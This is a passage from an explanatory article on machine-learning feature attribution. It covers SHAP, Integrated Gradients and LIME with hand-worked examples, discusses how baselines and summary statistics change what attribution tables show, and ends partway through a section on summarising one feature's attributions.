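# What feature attributions can tell you about a model

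## What feature attributions are and what a table of them contains

Feature attribution methods explain a single prediction of a machine-learning model by giving each input a number for its share in that prediction. For a model that estimates a patient's risk of some disease, the result might be +30 points for a fever and +30 for a cough. Analysts use these methods on models for credit scoring, medical diagnosis and other tasks, because most of these models have too many parameters for anyone to follow their workings directly. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced the best-known method, SHAP (Shapley additive explanations).

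People usually run an attribution method over hundreds or thousands of cases, collect the results in a table, and draw conclusions from it about the model and sometimes about the world the data came from. How well the table supports those conclusions depends on how the numbers in it were computed.

### Models, features and attributions

In attribution, a model is a function that takes a list of values and returns a number, such as a price, a probability or a risk score. Each entry in the list is a feature, such as a person's age or whether an email contains a certain word. A full list of values for one person or one email is a case, and the number the model returns for it is the prediction. An attribution is the signed number that a method assigns to one feature for one prediction. Attributions are in the units of the model's output, so those for a feature in dollars and a feature in metres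 are on the same scale, as Lundberg, Erion and Lee (2018) point out in *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles*.

Attributions are easy to calculate for a linear model. *Higher-Order Feature Attribution* (Butler, Feng and Djurić, 2025) gives the standard rule, which is to multiply the feature's coefficient by the difference between the feature's value and a comparison value. For example, if a model adds 2.2 to its output for each unit of a feature, the feature's value is 1 and the comparison value is 0.5, then the attribution is 2.2 × 0.5 = 1.1. Someone still has to choose the comparison value, and a different choice would change the attribution.

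Attribution is harder when features act jointly. Lundberg and colleagues showed 34 people, recruited online, a small decision tree for the risk of a disease. Patients with both a fever and a cough had a risk of 80, everyone else had a risk of about 0, and the average risk was 20. Asked how much of the 60-point rise from 20 to 80 was due to each symptom, participants most often split it equally, though some favoured the fever and a few the cough. Neither symptom alone raises the risk to 80, so the tree can't settle how to divide the rise, and an attribution method has to supply a rule for doing so.

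### The SHAP formula, step by step

SHAP uses a rule from game theory that Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 for dividing the proceeds of a joint venture among its members. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (Chen, Covert and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the rule with a company whose profit depends on which employees come to work. An employee's Shapley value is a weighted average of the extra profit the employee adds by joining each possible group of colleagues. SHAP replaces the employees with features and the profit with the model's prediction.

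Write v(S) for the prediction one would expect on knowing only the values of the features in a set S. If the model has n features, the SHAP value of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ ( |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ) × ( v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) )

The sum runs over every set S of features that leaves out i, and |S| is the number of features in S. The difference v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) is the marginal contribution of i, which is the change in the expected prediction from learning the value of i after the values of the features in S. The fraction in front weights this difference by the probability that exactly the features in S come before i when the features are in random order. The SHAP value is therefore the average marginal contribution of i over all n! orders.

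A model with three features is small enough to work through by hand:

f = 2.2a + 4bc

Here a, b and c are independent, and each is 0 or 1 with equal chance. Feature a adds 2.2 when it is 1, and b and c add 4 only when both are 1. The term 2.2a averages 1.1. The term 4bc averages 1 because b and c are both 1 in a quarter of cases, so the average prediction is 2.1.

When a = 1, b = 1 and c = 0, the model returns 2.2. The calculation for this case needs v(S) for each of the eight possible sets of known features. For example, if only b = 1 is known, 2.2a still averages 1.1, and 4bc averages 2 because c is 1 half the time, so v is 3.1.

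| Known features | none | a | b | c | a, b | a, c | b, c | a, b, c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected prediction | 2.1 | 3.2 | 3.1 | 1.1 | 4.2 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 2.2 |

Three features can be revealed in six orders. Revealing a, then b, then c takes the expected prediction from 2.1 to 3.2, then to 4.2, then down to 2.2, so the changes are +1.1, +1.0 and −2.0. The other five orders work the same way.

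| Order | Change from a | Change from b | Change from c |
|---|---|---|---|
| a, b, c | +1.1 | +1.0 | −2.0 |
| a, c, b | +1.1 | 0 | −1.0 |
| b, a, c | +1.1 | +1.0 | −2.0 |
| b, c, a | +1.1 | +1.0 | −2.0 |
| c, a, b | +1.1 | 0 | −1.0 |
| c, b, a | +1.1 | 0 | −1.0 |
| Average | +1.1 | +0.5 | −1.5 |

The formula gives the same result without a list of orders. For b, the empty set and the set {a, c} each have weight 1/3, and {a} and {c} each have weight 1/6. The marginal contributions of b are +1.0 after the empty set, +1.0 after {a}, and 0 after {c} and {a, c}, so the SHAP value is 1/3 + 1/6 = 0.5.

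The three attributions add up to 1.1 + 0.5 − 1.5 = 0.1, which is the prediction of 2.2 minus the average of 2.1. This property is called completeness, and it holds because every order starts at 2.1 and ends at 2.2, so the steps between must sum to the difference. Checking for completeness can catch arithmetic errors, but it is a weak test, because a method that gave all of the 0.1 to c would also pass. Lundberg and Lee therefore add two requirements. A missing feature gets no credit, and a feature's attribution never falls when the model changes so that the feature contributes more. They prove that, once v is fixed, only the Shapley formula meets all three requirements, but their theorem does not determine which v to use.

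Repeating the calculation for every case gives the full attribution table. Each row holds one case's feature values, its prediction and its attributions.

| a | b | c | Prediction | Attribution of a | Attribution of b | Attribution of c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1.1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | −1.1 | +0.5 | −1.5 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1.1 | −1.5 | +0.5 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 4.0 | −1.1 | +1.5 | +1.5 |
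| 1 | 0 | 0 | 2.2 | +1.1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 2.2 | +1.1 | +0.5 | −1.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 2.2 | +1.1 | −1.5 | +0.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 6.2 | +1.1 | +1.5 | +1.5 |

### Compared with what?

In the table, feature b has an attribution of +0.5 for the case a = 1, b = 1, c = 0, even though changing b to 0 would leave the prediction at 2.2. Because c is 0, the product is 0 with either value of b.

The explanation is the background distribution, or baseline, which is the reference cases the method compares a prediction with. In the example, these are the eight cases themselves, all equally likely. Merrick and Taly (2019) prove in *The Explanation Game* that SHAP values of this type are averages of simpler attributions, each of which compares the case with a single reference case. Feature b gets 0 against reference cases with b = 1, since its value is the same in both cases. It also gets 0 against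 those with b = 0 and c = 0, since the product is 0 throughout. It gets +2 against those with b = 0 and c = 1, which make up a quarter of the background, so its average is a quarter of 2, or 0.5. If an analyst restricted the background to cases with c = 0, b's attribution would be 0, with the same model and the same prediction.

The choice of background can change attributions a lot. Merrick and Taly describe a hiring model that accepts every man and rejects every woman. If the background is all applicants and 90 per cent of them are men, the average output is 0.9, and being male gets an attribution of only +0.10 for an accepted man. If half the background cases are men, it gets +0.50. They also explain a loan-default model's risk score of 0.28 for a high-income borrower, which was high enough for rejection. When the background was all applicants, the borrower's credit score, income and debt-to-income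 ratio each got 0.00. When it was accepted applicants only, they got 0.02, 0.02 and 0.03. A rejected borrower presumably wants the comparison with accepted applicants.

A single reference case is simpler but can be arbitrary. Chen, Covert and colleagues give the example of a linear model whose features are height, weight and gender, each with a reference value of zero. For the same man, gender gets an attribution of 0 if men are coded as 0 and −10 if men are coded as 1, even though both versions of the model make the same predictions.

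With real data the background is usually a sample, which adds noise. *Using 23 Years of ACS/SBC Data to Understand Backgrounds* (2026), an astronomical analysis, used 250 randomly chosen observations and cites advice in the SHAP documentation that 100 to 1,000 are generally adequate. Merrick and Taly found 100 too few for a model of hourly bike rentals. For one prediction of 210 rentals, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the attribution of the hour of day ran from −36 to 15, so even its sign was uncertain. With their full test set, the interval narrowed to between 0.0 and 5.1. That small average was misleading because positive and negative values cancelled, and in over 60 per cent of the individual comparisons the hour had the largest attribution of any feature.

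### Interventional and conditional SHAP

Fixing the reference cases still leaves open how to fill in the features whose values one pretends not to know. There are two common answers, and both feed into the same Shapley formula. Interventional SHAP draws the absent features from their overall distribution and ignores the values of the features that are present. Conditional SHAP draws them from their distribution among cases that share those present values. In symbols, with x for the case, X for a random case and R for the features outside S:

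- interventional: v(S) = E( f(x_S, X_R) )
- conditional: v(S) = E( f(X) | X_S = x_S )

Interventional and conditional SHAP agree for f = 2.2a + 4bc because its features are independent. They differ when features are correlated. *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) shows this with a model that returns its first feature and ignores its second, on data where the second is always a copy of the first. Both features are 0 or 1 with equal probability. When both are 1, the prediction is 1, which is 0.5 above the average prediction. Interventional SHAP assigns all of that +0.5 to the first feature. Conditional SHAP assigns +0.25 to each, because knowing that the second feature is 1 means the first is also 1, which raises the expected prediction to 1.

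Interventional SHAP compares the prediction with what the model would return if someone overwrote some of its inputs, while conditional SHAP compares it with the forecast of an observer who has seen only part of the case and infers what is likely about the rest.

Janzing and colleagues argue for the interventional version. They reason that a program's inputs cause its output, however the real quantities behind them are related, so a feature that the program never uses should get an attribution of zero. Critics answer that this method evaluates the model on impossible cases, where a trained model's behaviour may be meaningless. In the example above, it feeds the model a 1 and a 0, a pair that never occurs.

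In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue that the choice between interventional and conditional attributions depends on the purpose, and they compare the two on two tasks. In the first, they reset loan applicants' features to their average values, starting with the highest-ranked feature, and the predicted odds of default fell much faster when they followed the interventional ranking. This result follows almost directly from the algebra, because in a linear model the interventional attribution equals the change that such a reset produces. The second task was to find the 40 genes, among 1,000 candidates, that determined a simulated drug response. The conditional ranking recovered more of these genes, because it gave credit to genes that the model had passed over in favour of correlated ones.

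*Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) still calls the choice between interventional and conditional SHAP a source of controversy, while *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) describes the conditional version as standard. Conditional SHAP is harder to compute in practice because it requires estimating the distribution of the absent features for every combination of present ones. *The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019) found it highly sensitive to sparse data. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP in the conditional form, then approximated it by assuming independent features, which yields the interventional form. A table labeled "SHAP" may therefore contain either version. Many authors also write "marginal" for interventional and "observational" for conditional.

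### Integrated Gradients and LIME

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, proposed Integrated Gradients for models with smoothly varying outputs, chiefly neural networks. One picks a baseline case x′, such as a black image, and moves in a straight line from it to the case x. The attribution of feature i is the average slope of the output with respect to i along the line, times the distance that i travels:

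IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ ( x′ + t(x − x′) ) dt

Integrated Gradients attributions add up to f(x) − f(x′), so completeness holds relative to the baseline. The method needs only 20 to 300 evaluations, but its attributions can differ from those given by the Shapley rule. For example, suppose a model returns the smaller of two inputs, the baseline is (0, 0) and the case is (1, 3). Integrated Gradients gives the whole output of 1 to the first input, while the Shapley rule gives half to each input.

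LIME, introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), randomly removes parts of the case, for example by deleting words from a text, and records the model's prediction for each variant. It then fits a linear model with only a few features to these predictions, giving more weight to variants that resemble the original case. The linear model's coefficients are the attributions. In the paper's example, sneezing and headache count towards a diagnosis of flu, and the absence of fatigue counts against it. The attributions may not satisfy completeness, because the linear model's prediction can differ from the original model's even for the case being explained.

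### Five choices behind every number

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) sorts the methods described so far by five separate choices.

| Choice | Question | Where it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Value function | What does the absence of a feature mean? | SHAP, in all versions |
| Reference | Compared to what? | Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT |
| Path | Along what route from reference to case? | Integrated Gradients |
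| Perturbation distribution | Which variants count as nearby? | LIME |
| Conservation rule | What quantity does the method pass back through the network? | Layer-wise relevance propagation, DeepLIFT |

DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation divide a neural network's output among its inputs by working backward layer by layer.

Sarpong and Commey show how much the choice of baseline can change attributions, using the model f = x₁x₂ at the point (1, 1). From the baseline (0, 0), Integrated Gradients gives each feature 0.5. From (1, 0), it gives the first feature 0 and the second 1. Both results are correct because they measure changes from different baselines. Sarpong and Commey conclude that anyone who publishes attributions should state the choices behind them. For the eight-row table above, those choices are interventional SHAP as the method and all eight cases, equally weighted, as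 the background.

### From single rows to the whole model

Each row of an attribution table explains one prediction. The row a = 1, b = 1, c = 0 alone does not show that b matters only in combination with c. Butler and colleagues argue more generally that when the effect of one feature depends on another, one can still compute attributions for a prediction, but they do not reveal the dependence.

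Pooled rows contain information that a single row does not. In the rows with b = 1, the attribution of b is +0.5 where c is 0 and +1.5 where c is 1, while the attribution of a depends only on a. If the model were a sum of separate terms, one for each feature, interventional SHAP would give b the same attribution whenever b had the same value. The variation is therefore evidence of an interaction, and readers can see it only by comparing rows that list the feature values with the attributions.

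Pooling attributions from many predictions became practical when exact calculation became fast. With n features, calculating Shapley values directly requires v(S) for 2ⁿ sets of features, which is 8 sets for three features and more than a million for twenty. Lundberg and colleagues found a faster exact method for models built from decision trees. It takes 0.08 seconds to explain a prediction from a model with 1,000 trees and 100 features. They applied it to a model of mortality over 20 years, with 14 features and data on 9,932 people, and plotted every attribution as a dot. Age had the largest overall effect on the model's predictions. Systolic blood pressure had a large effect only for the minority of people whose blood pressure was high, a pattern that averaging each feature's attributions would have hidden.

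An analyst can use such a table to summarise one column of attributions, relate it to the feature's values (as a dependence plot does) or compare it with other columns. Each of these requires choices that don't arise with a single row. For example, the attributions of b average 0 over the eight rows because the positive and negative values cancel. To avoid this cancellation, Lundberg and colleagues rank features by mean absolute value, which is 1.1 for a and 1.0 for b. The ranking also depends on which rows are included. If the table held only the four cases with c = 1, explained against the same background, the mean absolute value for b would be 1.5 and b would rank above a.

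## Stating what an attribution output shows as a claim that can be checked

Nobody can check the claim "feature b matters more than feature a" until someone specifies which rows it covers and how importance is measured. In the eight-row table for f = 2.2a + 4bc, the claim is true over all eight rows if importance means the largest single attribution, because b's attribution reaches 1.5 and a's never exceeds 1.1. If importance means the mean absolute attribution, whether the claim is true depends on which rows are included.

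### Readings, relations and comparisons

Nuthalapati, Hinds and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing XAI Interpretation through a Reverse Mapping from Insights to Visualizations*, propose a format for filling in such details (XAI is short for explainable AI). They started from the columns of an attribution table and identified three kinds of claim that people can make about them:

- A reading, which they call "Read", summarises the attributions of one feature. It can give their average, their spread or the number of cases in which they are positive. For example, body mass index (BMI) has a positive attribution for more than 65 per cent of patients.
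- A value-attribution relation, which they call "Correlation", links a feature's values to its attributions. For example, the attribution of age tends to rise as age rises.
- A comparison sets the attributions of different features against each other. For example, BMI has a larger average positive attribution than blood pressure.

Each claim consists of variables, a relation and an optional condition that limits the claim to some cases, such as patients over 65. Here are some claims in this format about the eight-row table.

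| Kind | Variables | Relation | Condition | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | Mean absolute attribution of b | Equals 1.5 | c = 1 | True |
| Value-attribution relation | Value of b; mean attribution of b | Attribution rises with value | None | True: −1.0 at b = 0, +1.0 at b = 1 |
| Comparison | Mean absolute attributions of a and b | Larger for b than for a | None | False: 1.0 for b, 1.1 for a |
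| Comparison | Mean absolute attributions of a and b | Larger for b than for a | c = 1 | True: 1.5 for b, 1.1 for a |

The two comparisons differ only in their condition, which is enough to make one false and the other true.

A condition selects rows from a finished table without changing the background distribution. If an analyst mistakenly recalculated the attributions with only the c = 1 cases as background, the model would reduce to 2.2a + 4b for those cases, and every attribution of b would be +2 or −2 instead of +1.5 or −1.5. The format has no place for the background or the attribution method, so an analyst has to record them alongside the claim.

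### From a chart to a claim

Most people see attributions in charts rather than tables. Nuthalapati and colleagues describe three gaps between looking at such a chart and drawing a sound conclusion from it.

People can misread an attribution chart. They might, for example, try to read a feature's value from a point's position when the chart uses colour for the value. Chart designs vary enough that someone who has learned to read one can easily misread another. *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?*, a 2025 study of explanation charts, presented the same contribution values in six popular formats. Horizontal position stood for the size of a feature's effect in only one of them, the SHAP force plot. In the SHAP waterfall plot, bars also indicated the model's output.

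The chart may also not suit the claim, even if people read it correctly. A bar chart of mean absolute attributions is fine for comparing features but cannot show how an attribution changes with a feature's value. *XALIGN* (2026), a visual analysis tool, shows this with a heatmap that groups cases by feature value and colours each group by its mean signed attribution. For the example model, the cell for b = 1 would be +1.0, the average of +0.5 and +1.5, so the heatmap would hide the interaction between b and c.

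A claim about an attribution output can also be too vague to check. "Blood pressure is important", for example, fits almost any chart in which blood pressure appears. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that some experiment should be able to refute the main claim of a research paper on explainability. They used a language model to survey 617 such papers from three leading machine-learning conferences and found that only 11 per cent formally defined what the explanations were supposed to achieve.

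### A system for checking claims

Nuthalapati and colleagues built a prototype to close these gaps. A user looks at a chart and types an observation in ordinary words. GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, classifies the observation as one of the three kinds of claim, looks for a condition, and fills in a template. A rule-based program then turns the template back into a sentence, with a drop-down menu or blank field wherever the user left something out.

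Next, the system marks up the original chart. It fades everything unrelated to the claim and draws dashed lines at any threshold the claim includes, such as an age of 65. If the chart does not suit the claim, the system adds a second one. The prompts for this step include published design guidelines, such as using scatter plots rather than bar charts to show how two quantities are related.

The prototype's two demonstrations use a model that predicts diabetes progression from ten features. In one, a user sees a heatmap of attributions with a row for each feature and a column for each patient. The rows for blood pressure and serum triglycerides have different colour patterns, so the user concludes that the two features' attributions are uncorrelated. The system plots one set of attributions against the other, and the points form no visible pattern, which supports the claim.

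In the other case, a user sees a scatter plot of blood pressure against its attributions and writes, "Blood pressure contributes to increased diabetes progression in most patients." The system restates this as a claim that more patients have a positive attribution for blood pressure than a negative one. It then draws a beeswarm plot, which spreads the points out so that their number is easier to judge. More points are on the negative side, so the restated claim is false. Counting the positive and negative attributions would also have shown this, and more precisely than a chart.

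Nuthalapati and colleagues also tried the system with 25 people recruited online, who used it without supervision. Of these, 44 per cent said they could interpret the claims from the original charts alone, and 84 per cent called the additions "very helpful". When participants had not noticed that a statement was wrong, they recognised the error 56 per cent of the time after seeing the new charts.

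These results are encouraging but weak evidence that the method works. Helpfulness is the participants' own opinion, and no control group spent longer with the original chart instead. The 56 per cent figure measures performance, but Nuthalapati and colleagues do not report the number of errors behind it or how often a new chart led someone to abandon a correct claim. They call the evaluation preliminary and plan larger studies, like those other researchers have already run on attribution charts.

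In interviews, three people who had used the system under supervision all said it encouraged careful thinking, and one said that having to type out a claim had prompted him to think critically about the data. They also found some of the added charts confusing. One person asked about the attribution of age in a subgroup and got a heatmap in which it was unclear how to find the subgroup. All three thought users would need some knowledge of charts and explanation methods. The language model can also make mistakes when it restates a claim, so the user may end up checking something they did not mean.

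### What people want to know

The three kinds of claim describe what people can say about an attribution table. Earlier researchers instead listed questions people ask about AI systems, many of which attributions cannot answer.

Lim and Dey compiled an early list for context-aware software, such as phone apps that respond to a user's surroundings. Lim, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Why these Explanations?*, apply it to machine learning in general. Some of its "intelligibility queries" are about the system's state: its inputs, its output, the other outputs it could give and its certainty. The rest are about its reasoning:

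- Why did it give this output?
- Why did it not give another one?
- What would it do if the inputs were different?
- How could one get a different output?

Attributions are a standard way to explain why a model gave a particular output. Lim and colleagues considered them of little use for finding out how to get a different output, and knew of no attribution-based explanation that let people predict and control a system.

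Liao, Gruen and Miller (2020), in *Questioning the AI*, developed the XAI Question Bank, a list of user questions about AI in nine categories. Three cover the training data, the output and the model's performance. The other six are "how", "why", "why not", "what if", "how to be that" (what would have to change to get a different prediction) and "how to still be this" (what could change without affecting the prediction). To test the list, they interviewed 20 designers and user-experience specialists at IBM about the questions users of their AI products ask. Of the 170 questions they collected, 124 fitted the categories. They set aside 22 as too specific to one product and used the other 24 to add five new forms of question. Liao, Pribić and colleagues (2021), in *Question-Driven Design Process for Explainable AI User Experiences*, then used the bank to choose explanation methods based on what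 users ask. They tried the process with a team building a system to predict adverse events in healthcare.

The most extensive of these lists, in *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (Paterakis, Castellani and colleagues, 2025), has 112 questions. It arranges them by stage of work, from preparing the data to assessing the finished model, and marks which ones suit domain experts, data analysts and data scientists. Attributions are relevant mainly to the questions about model output, which include how feature importance varies between subgroups, whether particular interactions affect predictions, and whether the same features are important in different models.

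A value-attribution relation describes how a feature's attribution changes with the feature's value, but it is easy to mistake for an answer to a "what if" question about the prediction. For example, the claim that the attribution of b rises as b rises when c = 0 is true, since the attribution is −0.5 when b = 0 and +0.5 when b = 1. But changing b from 0 to 1 doesn't change the prediction, because c is 0. The attribution of c falls by 1.0 and cancels the rise. The XAI Question Bank matches "what if" questions with methods that show how the prediction changes when a feature changes, and "why" questions with attributions for a single prediction.

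### Claims that do not fit the format

An interaction is hard to state in the format because it involves one feature's attribution and another feature's value. In the example, the effect of b depends on c, but the mean attribution of b is 0 whether c is 0 or 1. The mean absolute attribution of b is 0.5 when c = 0 and 1.5 when c = 1, which the format can express as two readings with different conditions. But the interaction is the difference between those readings, and Nuthalapati and colleagues define a comparison as being between features, not between conditions.

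Their own diabetes cases also don't fit the definitions neatly. The blood pressure count is a reading because it concerns a single feature, but they call the restated version a comparison. A value-attribution relation links a feature's attributions to its own values, but the claim about blood pressure and triglycerides relates one feature's attributions to another's.

Claims that relate two sets of attributions are also easy to overinterpret. A weak correlation between two features' attributions doesn't show that the model treats the features separately. In the example, the attributions of b and c have a correlation coefficient of only 0.2, even though the model multiplies b by c. Attributions can also be perfectly correlated without any interaction, as when a model simply adds two features that always have equal values.

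The format also has no variable for the model, so it cannot express differences between models. Schoop, Wedin and colleagues (2022) show in *IMACS* why claims about these differences are useful. They trained two models to recognise five kinds of flower in photographs, one of them on data with a watermark on half of the sunflower images. The ordinary model was 94.9 per cent accurate on its test set, and the watermark model was 91.8 per cent accurate on its own. It is hard to tell from these accuracies what the watermark model had learned.

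Schoop and colleagues then divided each image in a sample into 16 segments and calculated attributions for the most influential segments. They used a third model to group segments that looked alike, and compared the two models' attributions within each group. In one group, which consisted almost entirely of watermarks, attributions towards "sunflower" were often high for the watermark model and mostly near zero for the ordinary model.

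Stating this result as a checkable claim requires a table for each model. Both tables should use the same attribution method and background, or the difference could come from those rather than the models. Comparing methods raises a similar problem because the format has no variable for the method either. *XALIGN* displays results from LIME and two SHAP algorithms side by side, so its users can make claims such as "the attribution of age is positive according to SHAP and negative according to LIME".

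### The table, the model and the world

Even a claim with every detail filled in may not be what its author meant. The sentence about blood pressure and diabetes has at least three meanings, and different evidence is relevant to each.

| Level | What the sentence means | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Table | Most rows have a positive attribution for blood pressure | A count of the rows |
| Model | For most patients, the model would predict less progression if their blood pressure were entered as lower | The model's predictions for changed inputs |
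| World | For most patients, high blood pressure makes diabetes progress faster | A trial, or observational data together with causal assumptions |

Nuthalapati and colleagues tested the first meaning and found it false, but the second could still be true. Suppose a model's prediction rises by one unit for each unit of blood pressure. Seven patients have a blood pressure of 80 and three have 100, so the average is 86. If these ten patients are the background, blood pressure's attribution is −6 for each of the seven and +14 for each of the three. Most patients have a negative attribution, yet entering a lower blood pressure for any of the ten would lower that patient's prediction. In a model like this, the number of positive attributions depends on how many patients are above average, and would not change if the effect of blood pressure were ten times as large.

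A claim can also be true of the table but false of the model. In the eight-row table, b has a positive attribution in all four cases with b = 1, but setting b to 0 would lower the prediction only in the two with c = 1.

Claims about a model need to be tested on the model. *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis* (Sheh and Monteath, 2018) distinguishes explanations that identify which features a model used from those that also describe how it used them. It puts importance statistics and saliency maps (images that highlight influential regions) in the first group. It also warns that an explanation produced from outside the model may be wrong on untested cases, and that in general the only way to find these errors is to probe the model on those cases. For some kinds of model, mathematical proofs also show limits on what attributions alone can establish about behaviour.

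The watermark experiment includes a test of this kind. Schoop and colleagues put the watermark on half of the test images of every kind of flower, not just sunflowers. The ordinary model was still 95.1 per cent accurate, but the watermark model's accuracy fell to 79.6 per cent. This supports the claim, suggested by the attributions, that the model was relying on the watermark. The evidence would be stronger if it included a count of how many of the new errors were other flowers labelled as sunflowers.

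The same experiment shows that a claim can be true of both the table and the model but false of the world. Watermarks counted towards "sunflower" in the attributions and affected the model's predictions, but they have nothing to do with sunflowers, because the researchers had added them. With real data, analysts seldom know where a pattern came from in such detail. Sarpong and Commey point out that most attribution methods measure associations relative to a chosen reference distribution. Reading these associations as causal effects requires assumptions about how the data arose, which authors rarely state and which are true even less often.

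Many people who use attributions want to learn about the world. Moshkovitz and colleagues surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners with experience of explanation methods, of whom 70.6 per cent had used feature attribution. Understanding patterns in data was one of the two most common goals among respondents, at 58.8 per cent. The most common way to check an explanation was to compare it with expert knowledge, at 44.1 per cent, and the same share said they did not know how to check an explanation's quality. Comparison with expert knowledge does not separate claims about the model from claims about the world. A botanist would rightly object to a chart in which watermarks are evidence of sunflowers, but the objection alone would not show whether the attributions had misdescribed the model or the model had learned something false. In the watermark experiment, the error was in the model, and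 an analyst who discarded the attributions as implausible would have missed it.

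## Summarising the attributions of one feature

You can summarise a feature's attributions in several ways, such as by taking their mean or maximum. Each summary measures something different, and two summaries can rank the same pair of features in opposite orders.

The model f = 2.2a + 4bc is enough to show this, but it has no rare features, which cause much of the trouble in practice. We therefore add a term 10r, where r is independent of the other features and equals 1 in 1% of cases. This leaves the attributions of a, b and c unchanged. The attribution of r is 10 × (1 − 0.01) = +9.9 when r = 1, and 10 × (0 − 0.01) = −0.1 when r = 0.

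| Summary | Question it answers | a | b | r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signed mean | Do the attributions lean up or down overall? | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Mean absolute value | How large is the attribution on average? | 1.10 | 1.00 | 0.20 |
| Root mean square | How large is it if big attributions count for more? | 1.10 | 1.12 | 0.99 |
| Median | What is the middle attribution? | 0 | 0 | −0.10 |
| Range | How far apart are the extremes? | 2.20 | 3.00 | 10.00 |
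| Maximum | What is the most it adds to any prediction? | 1.10 | 1.50 | 9.90 |
| Share of positive cases | How often does it push the prediction up? | 50% | 50% | 1% |

The median of r is accurate for 99 per cent of cases but does not reflect the +9.9 in the rest. The median of a is 0, although none of its attributions is 0. The share of positive cases ignores size, so it would still be 1 per cent for r if the coefficient were 0.01 instead of 10. The maximum and the range each depend on one or two cases, so a single data-entry error can determine them.

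### Why the signed mean is zero

All three signed means in the table are zero, as they are for any model with independent features when the rows of the table are also the background. This is because partial knowledge doesn't change the expected prediction on average. In the original example, the expected prediction is 3.1 for someone who knows that b = 1 and 1.1 for someone who knows that b = 0. These average 2.1, the same as with no knowledge. A marginal contribution is the difference between two such expected predictions, so it averages zero over all cases, and so does the SHAP value.

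Correlated features don't change the result. The same argument works for conditional SHAP. Interventional SHAP compares every case with every background case. The attributions from comparing Ann with Bob are the exact negatives of those from comparing Bob with Ann, so they cancel in the average. *Theoretical Evaluation of Asymmetric Shapley Values for Root-Cause Analysis* (2023) calls the signed average "pointless" for this reason.

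The claim that BMI has "a larger average positive attribution" than blood pressure therefore needs more precise wording. In the earlier example of ten patients, blood pressure has an attribution of −6 for seven and +14 for three. Suppose BMI has −9 for five and +9 for five, so that both features have a signed mean of zero. The claim is false if the average covers only patients with a positive attribution (14 for blood pressure, 9 for BMI), but true if the sum of the positive attributions is divided by all ten patients (4.2 for blood pressure, 4.5 for BMI). The second average is always half the mean absolute value, because the positive and negative attributions cancel out.

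A signed mean can be informative when the rows differ from the background, as with the average of +1.0 for b over the cases with b = 1, or when the output being explained depends on the true answer. For example, *Asymmetric Shapley values* (2019) explains the probability that a classifier gives to the correct label of each case. A feature's average attribution over the data then measures its share of the classifier's accuracy, defined as the average probability given to the correct label.

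### Mean absolute value and root mean square

Most software ranks features by mean absolute attribution, which puts a above b in the example. The root mean square puts b first, because squaring gives more weight to large attributions. Half of b's attributions have size 1.5 and half have size 0.5, so their root mean square is √((2.25 + 0.25)/2) ≈ 1.12, compared with 1.10 for a. Which feature is more important depends on whether one large shift in a prediction matters more than several small ones with the same total.

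*Theoretical Evaluation of Asymmetric Shapley Values for Root-Cause Analysis* also objects that the mean absolute value has no theoretical foundation. The root mean square has a clearer link to the model's behaviour. Because the signed mean is zero, squaring the root mean square gives the variance of each feature's attributions. If the model is a sum of separate terms in independent features, these variances add up to the variance of the predictions. This no longer holds when features interact. In the original example, the variances for a, b and c add up to 3.71, but the predictions have a variance of 4.21. *InstaSHAP* (2025) recommends checking whether the variance is above zero to decide whether a feature matters to a model overall, since a feature that matters can still have an attribution of zero in a single case.

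Neither measure shows the direction of a feature's effect. Kim, Choi and colleagues (2025) prove in *φ-Table* that a feature can have a large mean absolute attribution and no overall direction. For example, a model of risk might give body temperature an attribution of +1 when it is low, −2 when normal and +1 when high. If these are equally common, the mean absolute value is 1.33, but a straight line fitted to the predictions would be flat. Kim and colleagues propose publishing the coefficients of such a linear fit next to the importance scores, along with their uncertainty and a measure of how closely the fit matches the model.

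The mean absolute value also mixes the size of an effect with how common it is, as *Explainable AI for Trees* (2019) points out. In the table, r has by far the largest effect on a single prediction but the smallest mean absolute attribution. The default order in SHAP's *beeswarm plot* favours broad average impact over rare, large impacts, according to its documentation, which also shows how to sort by maximum absolute value instead.

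Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026) met this problem in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, a study of reward models, which score chatbot responses so that developers can train chatbots on the scores. They fitted a second model to predict how well a reward model would judge a pair of responses, then calculated attributions for the second model's features. One group of features recorded rare events, such as text in a language other than English or a violation of a safety policy. These features had large effects when they were present, but the group's mean absolute attribution was at most 0.01, compared with at least 0.44 for the identity of the chatbots that wrote the responses. They judged the mean absolute value inappropriate for such features, so they added a summary of how highly each feature ranks within a case, using only the cases in which the two responses differ on that feature.

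### What averaging concealed in two models

*Summarize with Caution* (Okeson, Caruana and colleagues, 2021) compared four summaries of a feature's attributions on two models. The summaries were the mean absolute value, the range, the "typical range" from the 5th to the 95th percentile, and the share of cases in which the feature had one of the three largest absolute attributions. One model was trained on the Adult dataset, drawn from the 1994 US census, to predict whether a person earned at least $50,000 a year. The other was trained on NHANES, a long-term health study, to predict a person's risk of death.

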